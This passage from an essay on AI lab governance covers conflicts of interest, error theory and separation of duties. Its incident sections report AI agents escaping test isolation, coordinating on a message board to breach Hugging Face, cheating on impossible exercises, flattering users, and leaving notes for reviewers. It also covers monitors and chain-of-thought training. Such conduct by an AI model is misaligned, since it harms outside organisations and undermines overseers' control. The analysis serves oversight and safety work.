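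None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, which it had verbally agreed not to do. Hard benchmarks cost money, and companies often want confidentiality before a launch. The later rise in scores suggests that models really were getting better at mathematics. But OpenAI had a commercial interest in an impressive result, and the secrecy kept readers from asking about its access to the problems when the result was news. Epoch also had a secondary interest, because OpenAI went on to commission more work from it.

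### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on the day the model launched in September 2026. The scores came from two different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls, among other things, what it can remember. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% with another that used features designed by OpenAI. This second harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and summarised long histories. The higher score cost about $19,000 to produce, compared with $26,000 for the lower one.

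ARC Prize presented the 62.7% score as the fair comparison between companies, and the 99.9% as what Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI built for it. It said it wasn't claiming that Astra was artificial general intelligence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* put the 99.9% in its opening paragraphs. A later table compared that figure with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both from the standard harness. A footnote identified Astra's harness as OpenAI's own but did not include the 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like comparison with Sol as 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an enormous gain. TNW admits that it had published the mismatched comparison itself.

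OpenAI has a serious technical argument for its harness, which it made five weeks before Astra came out. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI explained that the official harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves, as OpenAI does in its own products, raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize had replied that one standard method without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable, since a customer and a scientist may want to know different things.

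The technical argument doesn't justify the table, though. Strands Agents, which makes a harness, claims that Claude Opus 5 reached 99.95% with its software. The figure is the vendor's own, but if it is even roughly right, a table of every model's best score would show hardly any gap. OpenAI may have copied its rivals' scores from the official leaderboard, as companies usually do. Because it stood to gain from looking far ahead, it had little reason to notice the mismatch.

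The score also changed before publication. Forlini reports that a draft for journalists gave Astra 98.6%. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6% at the maximum reasoning setting and 99.9% two settings lower, so OpenAI apparently switched to the best of six scores. Its page states that it reports the highest score at any setting. The difference is trivial here, but the method is the same as publishing the best of 27 variants.

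Other figures in OpenAI's post kept changing after launch. Astra's rate of made-up answers went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%, while two Anthropic models' scores on a health test went up. OpenAI described the changes as corrections meant to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are common because the model and test settings are often still shifting, and that companies should explain what changed. Because some of the changes favoured OpenAI and others didn't, they look more hasty than planned.

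### Four remedies

Disclosure tells readers about an interest so that they can allow for it. This works only if they know how much to allow, and if the adviser doesn't change the advice in response. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested both conditions in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). People guessed the value of jars of coins from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers who could look at the jars up close sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. In some cases the experimenters told the guessers that their adviser earned more for high guesses.

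Advisers with a conflict suggested higher values than those without one, and higher still when the guessers knew about the conflict. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that a jar holds $18. An adviser with an undisclosed conflict suggests $22, and the guesser lowers this to $20. When the conflict is disclosed, the adviser suggests $27, and the guesser lowers this to $22. The guesser now discounts the advice more but ends up further from the true value. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, and may also feel that exaggeration is fair once the guesser has been warned.

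The coin-guessing task was artificial because the guessers couldn't inspect the jar or ask anyone else. Cain's later dissertation examined which organisational settings might make the problem better or worse. Disclosure probably does more good when people can respond by doing something other than adjusting a number. If Epoch had told the mathematicians about OpenAI's involvement at the start, they could have declined to contribute.

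Recusal takes the person with the interest out of the decision. ARC Prize, which takes donations from AI laboratories, requires its staff and board members to disclose shares, advisory roles and past or pending jobs at any laboratory whose models it tests. Anyone with such an interest must stay out of decisions about testing that laboratory and publishing its results. Recusal works only if someone competent who doesn't share the interest can take over, and a small nonprofit can probably find that person more easily than a company that pays most of its staff in shares. It also fails if the recused person keeps influencing the work informally.

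Divestment removes the financial interest. An employee can sell the shares, or a company can pay its safety testers in cash from the start. Friendships, ambition and loyalty remain, and the agents paid a fixed fee in the experiments were still biased. Putting the shares in a trust wouldn't help until the trustee sold them, because the employee would know what the trust held.

The remaining remedy is to fix the test and the pass mark before anyone sees a result. This restricts the choices that an interest could influence, so it can limit the effect of loyalty as well as money, even if nobody knows which is present. A company that had to name its variant, harness and reasoning setting in advance couldn't pick the best score afterwards. But people can still write a lenient rule or make exceptions to a strict one. In November 2026, ARC Prize's testing policy capped each evaluation run at $10,000,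 yet the lowest cost in its table of Astra results was over $17,000. There may be a good reason, such as donated computing credits, but a cap is only useful if anyone who exceeds it has to explain why.

### The remedies in the launch case

The head of testing owns shares in the company and has to reach a finding based on scores of 57% and 63% and the views of five biologists, two of whom are worried.

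If she only discloses the shares, the board learns that her finding of "threshold not reached" might be biased, but it can't correct for that by subtracting 10% from a yes-or-no finding. If the board notes the conflict and approves the launch, disclosure has achieved almost nothing, and it may have made her feel that the doubt is now the board's responsibility. Disclosure helps if it leads to further action, such as when a rule requires the board to ask a second person without shares to read the biologists' notes.

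Recusal would give the finding to somebody else, which wouldn't help much if that person were a deputy who also owns shares. An outside biologist on a fixed fee would be better, provided the company can't drop her for giving an unwelcome answer. The recusal also has to start before testing, because by the time the finding is due, the head of testing has already chosen the prompts and decided to stop after two runs.

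With ten days to go, it is too late for her to divest. Her shares may not have vested, or the rules after a stock market listing may stop her from selling. For the next model, it would be worth paying whoever has her job in cash rather than shares.

A rule written in advance would help most here. Under the company's existing rule, a score below 60% counts as evidence of safety, but the rule doesn't specify which score. The model passes if the first run counts, just fails if the average counts, since that is exactly 60%, and clearly fails if the highest score counts. Each choice sounds reasonable, which is why she shouldn't make it after seeing the numbers. The rule could specify five runs with the strongest prompts available, count the highest score, and treat the model as over the threshold if two or more biologists think a novice would get real help. Under that rule, the 63% score would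 put the model over the threshold, and the six weeks of work on safeguards would begin.

Whoever writes the rule may also own shares, and will know that a strict rule can cause delays. But they won't know which launch it will delay, or whether they will still work at the company by then. Even so, someone without shares should approve the rule. Unexpected events will still require judgement, for example if a biologist misunderstands half the questions. The company should let someone without a conflict of interest decide such cases and write down why.

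### From medicine and accounting to AI laboratories

The effect of taking a side seems likely to carry over to AI testing. The auditors were trained professionals with clear ethical rules, and they still leaned towards their client when the rules they were applying were ambiguous. Dangerous-capability tests are at least as ambiguous, and the people who run them usually work for the developer. The medical finding about conclusions that go further than the results should carry over too, because an AI safety report also presents its numbers separately from its verdict.

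The sizes of these effects don't carry over to AI. The ratio of 1.27 comes from hundreds of trials with different sponsors, and nobody has a comparable set of AI safety tests. The finding that pay had no effect doesn't carry over either, because the stakes were so small. Experiments that change how real auditors are paid, such as one in the Indian state of Gujarat, give more direct evidence about the effect of money.

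Sponsors also want different things. A drug company wants its product to look effective. An AI company wants high scores in mathematics, but a high score on a test of whether its model can help make biological weapons can delay its launch. All three AI cases concern attempts to make models look capable, so they are only indirect evidence about whether companies underestimate danger. A safety team could underestimate danger without falsifying anything if it did less of what raised the other scores, by testing fewer variants, writing weaker prompts and using a harness without memory.

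## How development mistakes arise and pass unnoticed

A safety finding can also be wrong when nobody involved stands to gain from the error. In one version of the launch case, the finding is wrong because a script copies a test score into the wrong field. The engineer who wrote the script has no reason to want this error, and it could happen even if nobody at the company owned shares.

### Slips, mistakes and latent conditions

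James Reason, a British psychologist who studied industrial accidents, classified errors in *Human Error* (1990) by whether the fault lies in the plan or in how it is carried out. In a slip, the plan is sound but the person carries it out wrongly, usually because their attention is elsewhere. A programmer who means to type a plus sign and types a minus has made a slip. In a mistake, the person does what they intended, but the plan is bad. If a safety team treats any model that scores below 60% on a test as safe, but a model that scores 55% can help a novice make a weapon, the team has made a mistake in this narrower sense. Reason treated violations separately because they involve knowingly breaking a rule, as with the unauthorised changes to the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025.

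A colleague who rereads the code has a good chance of spotting a wrong sign. Mistakes in the plan itself, such as a badly chosen pass mark, are harder to catch because the work goes as intended, and a colleague with the same training may well have chosen the same pass mark.

Reason also described latent conditions, weaknesses that go unnoticed in an organisation until they combine with somebody's slip. At the company in the launch case, nobody tests the scripts that fill in forms, because they aren't part of the model. The launch form also shows scores without a link to the raw results. These weaknesses may do no harm for two years, until an engineer pastes the wrong variable name and nobody can see the error from the form. If the company disciplines the engineer and changes nothing else, the next slip can get through in the same way.

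Latent conditions are much easier to identify after an accident. Every organisation has hundreds of imperfect procedures, and managers have to guess which to fix first. Once an accident has happened, anyone can pick out the two that contributed to it and ask why nobody fixed them.

### Are accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. He had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several small failures combined in a way that the operators couldn't understand at the time. Perrow thought such accidents happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Their parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see, and one event quickly leads to the next, so there is little time to step in. Extra safety devices may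 not help, because they add more parts that can interact.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to contradict him. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres are complex and leave little time for correction, yet they had few serious accidents. Their staff trained constantly, checked one another's work and treated small oddities as warnings. In an emergency, whoever knew most made the decisions, regardless of rank. The researchers' explanation became known as high-reliability theory.

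The Berkeley group had picked organisations with good records, so it couldn't show that these habits caused the records. Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the US military's handling of nuclear weapons during the Cold War. He found a long series of near misses, which he thought fitted Perrow's theory better.

AI development is complex in Perrow's sense. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff saw that Mythos Preview, a model then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that didn't mention one. The habit had spread from other training tasks that did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company went back to a copy of the model from before the habit appeared, losing three days of training.

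The easy remedy also shows that training is often loosely coupled. Engineers save copies of a model along the way and can stop a run for a week without endangering anyone, which the operators of a damaged reactor can't do. The coupling gets tighter when agents act on live systems, and once a company has published a model's weights, it can't recall them. Perrow's pessimism therefore seems most justified late in the pipeline, while the habits of a carrier crew are more likely to work earlier. But a carrier crew learns from thousands of similar landings, whereas an AI laboratory changes its models every few months, so last year's experience may not help much.

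### Why nothing crashes

Ordinary software often stops or shows an error message when something is wrong, but training usually continues. The algorithm adjusts the weights to improve whatever number the programmers chose, even if they chose the wrong one.

In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes a programmer who adds mirror images to a set of training photographs but forgets to swap the labels for left and right. The network may still do fairly well, because it can learn to recognise mirrored pictures and reverse its answers. Suppose it scores 86% on a test but would have scored 88% without the error. Nobody knows the 88% figure, so 86% looks like a decent score.

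A coding mistake at OpenAI in 2019 had a much worse effect on the model, though it stayed inside the laboratory. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes a code change that reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the answers that people had rated worst. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed a penalty that kept the model's text close to ordinary language, so the text stayed fluent. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, and the model therefore learned to write only that kind of text.

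The staff were asleep and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. The raters could see what was happening but had no way to stop it. Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving raters an equivalent of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line.

In 2026, Anthropic found a less visible fault. It had accidentally trained on its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer, in a fraction of its runs. Staff read this text for signs of bad intentions, and the company tries not to train on it because a model rewarded for good-looking reasoning may learn to hide what it is really doing. Task scores couldn't have revealed the error, since a model that hides its reasoning can score just as well. Anthropic traced the fault to several misconfigurations in its training software. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for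 about a month, rebuilt the software and added technical measures against the same error.

A safeguard can also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on conversations with its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A filter that is off raises no alarms, just like a working filter that receives only harmless questions. Anthropic could have told the difference by regularly sending a forbidden test question and checking that the filter blocked it.

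### What three checks are worth

Companies try to catch silent faults by checking more than once. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of faults, and their misses are independent, so a fault missed by one is no more likely to be missed by the others. All three then miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of faults, which is 10 out of every 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each check's failures come from a cause that all three share, such as three managers reviewing the same launch form after the script has filled it in wrongly. The shared cause makes all three checks miss the same 1% of faults (a tenth of 10%). Each check misses about 9.1% of the remaining faults, which keeps its overall miss rate at 10%, and all three miss about 0.075% of them. In total, about 1.07% of faults get through, or 107 out of 10,000, roughly eleven times as many as before.

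| Number of checks | Faults missed by all, if independent | Faults missed by all, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.82% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

An auditor who tested the checks one at a time wouldn't notice any of this, because each still catches 90% of faults. Adding a fourth check is nearly useless while the shared cause remains. Halving the shared part, from a tenth to a twentieth of each check's failures, helps much more and lowers the combined miss rate of three checks to about 0.59%. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and nuclear plant assessors estimate the shared part from records of past failures. The one-tenth share used here is invented, and AI developers have far shorter records to work from.

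Reviewers' errors can have a common cause even when the reviewers haven't read the same form. For example, they may all own shares in the company, or have learned the same methods from the same people.

### The flattering update

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, passed several checks that shared a weakness. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI later explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened another reward that had limited the sycophancy.

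Before the release, the new version did well on automatic tests, and the small number of users OpenAI gave it to seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process did not test for it. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' vague impression against the favourable results. It released the new version, and later said that this had been the wrong decision.

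The user trial was a poor check on this fault. A user who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up will probably also prefer the flattering version in a trial, so the reward and the trial were likely to err in the same direction. The testers were judging something else, but "slightly off" is weak evidence, and a company that held back every model somebody felt uneasy about would release very few. A better response would have been to ask the testers for examples and spend a few days turning them into a test.

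OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. The company promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when metrics were good, to give testers' impressions more weight, and to add tests for sycophancy.

### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It had turned off the usual safeguards to see what the models could do and relied on isolation to keep the agents off the internet. The isolation failed, and between July 11 and 13 agents broke into live systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

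Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. The details come from the technical report OpenAI published in August. In late May, about six weeks before the breach, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some agents reaching the internet without permission. The people who later made decisions about the agents don't seem to have had this information.

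On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. In Reason's terms this was a mistake, because staff noticed the problem, investigated it and made the wrong decision.

The internal software service the agents were using for their messages broke down on July 4. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' passwords, rebuilt the service and reported the flaw to the software's maker. But the leaders overseeing the response still didn't know about the message board or understand why it was important. OpenAI restarted the evaluations on July 7, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again.

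The responders in July had repaired the fault they were looking at, but they had not dealt with agents in separate tests working together, which two groups of their colleagues had already seen. A shared list of open incidents, with a rule that everyone read it before restarting a run, might have been enough to connect the three discoveries.

OpenAI also had automatic monitors that could have helped. They read its models' chains of thought on many training runs and on most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the estimate may be too favourable because OpenAI had improved its monitoring for the investigation, knowing what the agents had done.

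Nobody had dealt with the faults in the test either. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and the ExploitGym paper had said that some might be impossible. Of the exercises that the agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among these 198. When agents couldn't solve an exercise honestly, they spent their time looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI could have removed the unsolved exercises, but they are also the ones that would show whether a new model was better than the last. METR adds that it isn't always easy to establish that an exercise is impossible.

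Hugging Face found the attack before OpenAI did, and announced a security incident on July 16. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI made the connection only on July 20, while following up a separate alert about its own systems.

Perrow's concept of tight coupling explains the last few days better than the six weeks before them. From July 8 the agents moved fast, and a committee that met weekly would have responded too late. In May and June, however, OpenAI could have stopped the run and accepted some delay. A carrier crew would probably have stopped to investigate after the first sighting.

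OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Under this rule, the staff on call in June would have needed a reason to let the run continue, rather than a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also writing down which events staff must report to whom, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It now requires monitors on all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

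Almost all of this information comes from OpenAI. METR's investigators spent six days at the company and examined how the agents behaved, but their remit did not cover the company's response or the period in May when staff first saw the message board. No outsider has published an account of why the on-call staff advised against stopping.

### One contractor, three developers

OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity evaluations, according to a letter from the office of US Rep. Casar. Among 141,006 runs, Anthropic found six in which its models had got into real organisations' systems, according to its announcement, quoted in Willison (2026). The six runs belonged to three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months.

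Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran the evaluations with Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company has explained the misunderstanding in detail, but it could easily have arisen if each thought the other was responsible for closing the connection.

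Somebody should have checked before each evaluation that the environment was sealed. Anthropic admits that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the way the environment was set up. It had spent the spring tightening its security, but says this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live and generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

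Sampling is a weak check on such rare events. If reviewers had read a random 1% of the runs, they would have had about a 6% chance of finding any of the six. Reading 10% would have raised that chance to about 47%. Anthropic said in a later assessment that its tests before release also hadn't shown that its models could be misaligned to this degree.

Representative Casar complains in his letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That seems a fair description of the monitoring at the time. To its credit, Anthropic looked for incidents as soon as a competitor's disclosure gave it a reason to, and published what it found. It now asks its partners to check the isolation before every evaluation, to confirm that each exercise has a solution, and to monitor runs as they happen. It has also added a deliberately misconfigured exercise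 with no permitted solution to its own tests.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from three Irregular customers, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, reached the internet and compromised outside organisations while Irregular was testing them. This OpenAI incident is separate from the attack on Hugging Face. According to ComplexDiscovery, an Irregular spokesperson said that the Meta incident came from the same problem with the test environment as Anthropic's. OpenAI also blamed a misconfigured environment but did not say whether the fault was the same.

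Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that internet access was "unintentionally made available" in a few cases. The company attributed the failures to human oversight, according to the headline of Johnson (2026), *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. Whatever the exact mistake was, it could affect several developers because they had all hired the same firm.

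Because these companies all used the same tester, they could all have been missing the same fault. A board member at one of them might still have been somewhat reassured that competitors using that tester had reported no problems. If each developer had hired a different firm, one wrong setting would probably have affected only one of them.

Sharing a contractor has advantages too. Irregular can correct a fault once for all its customers, and a firm that works with several laboratories can spot shared problems that each might think were unique to it. Few firms can do this work. Developers could keep most of the benefit by verifying the isolation themselves with their own tools, since a mistake at Irregular wouldn't affect that check.

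A different contractor wouldn't have prevented every incident. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model still took unauthorised actions. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

### Deadlines and honest error

The researchers who reversed the sign in 2019 would almost certainly have made the same error even if they had had nothing at stake, since the bug ruined their own experiment. Irregular's open connection also looks like an honest error, because it damaged the firm's reputation with its most important customers.

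The GPT-4o decision is harder to classify. OpenAI had a release ready, and its data suggested that users liked it. A manager with no interest in the company's growth might have made the same choice, because people often trust a measurement more than a feeling. But a product that users like also makes money, so the evidence that persuaded OpenAI also gave it a commercial reason to release. It is unclear from the company's explanation which of these reasons mattered, and the managers themselves may not know.

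The restart on July 7 is ambiguous for the same reason. The responders had closed the hole they knew about, so it was reasonable to think the evaluations were safe again. They may also have felt pressure to finish testing models that other teams were waiting for. OpenAI's published documents don't give the reasons for the restart.

Anthropic's account of its spring backlog describes mistakes made under production pressure. The company was producing training environments faster than its systems could check them, and a person had to decide about each one that the automatic review flagged. Some reviewers dismissed real faults as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer. During the April freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. Each wrong dismissal may have been an honest mistake by someone with a long queue, but the queue was long because the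 company had chosen to produce environments at that speed. Anthropic also chose to slow down, and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

A company can look in its own records for evidence that deadlines affect reviewers' decisions. Suppose reviewers dismiss 20% of flags in an ordinary month and 45% in the week before a big training run. More of that week's flags might be false alarms, so someone who doesn't know the dates should recheck a sample of dismissed flags from both periods. If the dismissals from the week before the run were wrong much more often, the deadline probably contributed. This wouldn't show whether a particular reviewer was thinking about the deadline or was just tired, but the company could reduce both problems by giving reviewers more time.

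One-off decisions such as the GPT-4o launch don't allow this kind of comparison. The most a company can do is record the reasons and deadlines when it makes the decision, before anyone knows the outcome.

### Reviews without blame

After an incident, many software companies hold a blameless review, a practice they adapted from aviation and medicine. The participants reconstruct what happened, assuming that everyone involved meant well and acted reasonably on what they knew. The review ends with a list of changes, and nobody is punished for what they admit. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book about how Google runs its services, describes the method.

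The aim is to get people to say what went wrong, since the company can't fix the script if the engineer doesn't mention the wrong variable name. US aviation has worked on a similar principle since 1976, when NASA began to collect confidential reports from pilots and others. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

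Critics object that a blameless review can leave nobody responsible. If the process caused the failure, the people who designed it can avoid responsibility as easily as the engineer who made the mistake. This is a serious objection at an AI company, where the managers who decide how many reviewers to hire and how fast to work may own far more shares than the reviewers do. A blameless review is fair to a junior employee who had no control over the conditions that led to the failure, but it is much too lenient on an executive who was warned about them three times and did nothing.

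Reason held that an organisation should forgive honest errors but still punish recklessness. To tell them apart, he recommended asking whether another person with the same training would have done the same thing in the same situation. This test probably clears the on-call staff at OpenAI in June. They had found the message board, but OpenAI's later promises of clearer rules on when to escalate suggest that the existing rules gave them little guidance. The published documents do not identify, even by role, who was supposed to write those rules. It is also unclear whether anybody had told that person that they were missing.

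OpenAI's two accounts, published on the same day, also differ on how much the company could have been expected to do. In the technical report, OpenAI says that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its shorter public post, it says that they "should have". Only the second wording admits a failure, which a company facing lawsuits and official inquiries might hesitate to do.

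Outside reviewers have to make a similar compromise. METR acknowledges that it knew a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. The Decoder reports that after the incident METR called on companies to log such cases systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least check the companies' own investigations. METR proposes asking what drove the models to misbehave and how their training produced that behavior. A full review would also need to ask what drove the staff to act as they did, including what they knew on June 27, what they thought they would lose by stopping, and who would have complained.

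A company can keep a review blameless and still hold someone responsible for the repair. In the launch case, the reviewers wouldn't punish the engineer for the faulty script, but they would give a named manager a deadline for linking the launch form to the raw results. The board would question that manager if the deadline was missed.

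## Separation of duties in training, internal use and release

In the launch case, the faulty script came into use because one engineer could write and install it without anyone else's agreement. Separation of duties means that no one person can both make and approve a consequential change. This rule would have required a second person to look at the script before it filled in any forms. It would also have made it harder for a dishonest head of testing to delete a result alone.

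### What counts as separation

*SoD*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes separation of duties as the principle that no user should have enough privileges to misuse a system on their own. Its example is payroll, where the person who authorises a paycheck shouldn't also be able to prepare one. A company can assign roles in advance so that nobody holds both, or it can use a two-person rule, under which any authorised user can start an operation but a different authorised user has to complete it.

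Code review becomes separation of duties only when the system blocks a change until someone other than the author has approved it. Many software teams already ask colleagues to read each other's code, which is a good way to find mistakes, but the author often picks the reader, can ignore the comments, and can sometimes install the change anyway. SLSA's *Source*, part of a security standard for software, reserves its top level for organisations in which two trusted people review every change to the protected parts of the code.

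Restricting access isn't enough to separate duties. If only one engineer has the password to the training system, that engineer can still do whatever he likes there. Companies enforce the separation through access controls, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, which reproduces a US government security control. Under the control, the staff who manage access also shouldn't manage the audit records. Otherwise an administrator could give himself a permission, use it and erase the evidence.

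Separation of duties helps prevent both abuse and error. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* notes that a fraudster has to find an accomplice, and that a second person also reduces mistakes. Companies often adopt the rule to address one of these problems and then assume they have covered the other.

### A new reward, step by step

A researcher at a hypothetical company is training a model to write code. She uses the all-or-nothing rule described earlier and has found that some rewarded programs merely contain the ten expected outputs. She wants to add ten hidden tests and set the reward to the share of hidden tests a program passes.

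She files a request with the exact code, the training runs it will affect and the date she wants it to start. She also has to give her reason, which is that 3% of the rewarded programs in her last sample were fakes, and she expects the new rule to bring that below 0.5%. She adds that the average reward will probably fall at first. Other people can then compare the result with what she wrote.

An engineer from another team, assigned by rota, then reads the code. His job is to work out how a program could score well without solving the problem. He notices that the model's programs can open the folder containing the hidden tests, so she moves the tests.

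She then runs a test, scoring 500 old answers under both rules and reading the ones where the rules disagree most. This takes about an hour and would expose a reversed sign like the one at OpenAI in 2019, because the best answers would get the lowest scores. She also does a short run on a small model to check whether the number of fakes falls.

The head of training infrastructure gives the final approval. He checks that the version about to go live was reviewed and tested, and that the person seeking approval dealt with the engineer's objection. He approves a fingerprint of the file, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anyone edits a single character. Without the fingerprint, the person seeking approval could get it for one version and install another. A small team could let the reviewer also give the final approval, since the rule requires only two people.

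The training system then installs the approved file itself. It logs the names, the time, the file's fingerprint and the point in training when the new reward took effect, and none of the three can edit the log. If the model later starts behaving oddly, staff can look up what changed beforehand.

Restoring the old rule would take a minute, but it would not undo what the model had already learned from the new one. The company therefore saves a copy of the weights before the change and decides in advance what would make it return to that copy. Anthropic used such a copy to undo the odd habit in Mythos Preview. Any one person should be able to stop the run, but restarting it should require two people, because a mistaken restart can do much more harm than the delay from a mistaken stop.

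### Prompts, data, weights and releases

A system prompt is the written instructions that a company puts in front of every conversation with its chatbot. An edit requires no retraining of the model and can reach every user within minutes, so the test has to be quick. Staff can run the old and new prompts on a few hundred ordinary questions, most of them unrelated to the edit, and look for answers that changed when they shouldn't have. Staff can easily reverse the edit because the model itself hasn't changed.

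Training data is much harder to check. Suppose a company adds ten million documents and someone has slipped in 500 bad ones. A reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has about a 5% chance of seeing any of the bad ones. The second person therefore has to check where the files came from and which scripts handled them, and the training system should reject any file whose fingerprint doesn't match the approved list. Deleting the bad documents later won't remove what the model has learned from them, so the company may have to repeat part of the training.

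An employee with access to model weights might copy them. The company can cancel the employee's access but can't recover a copy that has already left its systems, so employees must get approval before they can open the weights. Each approval should be for a stated task and expire when the task ends, so that a researcher who needed the weights for one afternoon's experiment can't still open them a year later.

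At a release gate, work stops until a named person confirms that the model meets written conditions. This approver judges findings more than code. In the launch case, the head of testing writes the finding, so someone else should confirm it, preferably not the product manager whose launch date depends on the answer. The approver needs the raw results as well as the launch form.

### Two unapproved changes to Grok

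xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, blamed unapproved edits to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, twice in about three months in 2025. In February, Grok briefly censored sources that discussed Musk and President Trump spreading misinformation. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had pushed through a change without approval, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. In May, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies to people who had asked about something else entirely.

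According to xAI's explanation, which VentureBeat printed in full, someone bypassed the company's review process at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14 and changed the prompt so that Grok would give a specific response on a political topic. xAI had reversed the change by the time Bloomberg Law published *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised extra checks to prevent employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team to respond to bad answers at any hour. It also began publishing its prompts on GitHub.

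xAI had a review process in May, but it apparently lacked software to block unreviewed edits, even though it had good reason to install some after February. The company didn't name the person or explain how the edit got through, and VentureBeat found it unclear whether the motive was political, a grievance or a failed experiment. The motive hardly matters for the control, because an employee who skips review to try something out relies on the same gap as one who wants to promote a cause.

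Publishing the prompts lets outsiders spot a change, but only after it has gone live, and only if the published text is the text in use. It also lets them criticize approved instructions, such as one quoted by Newsday that Grok should not "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". Others may think an instruction like that is bad even if two people properly approved it. Separation of duties also does little to restrain an owner who can tell both approvers what to approve.

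### Why internal use slips past the gate

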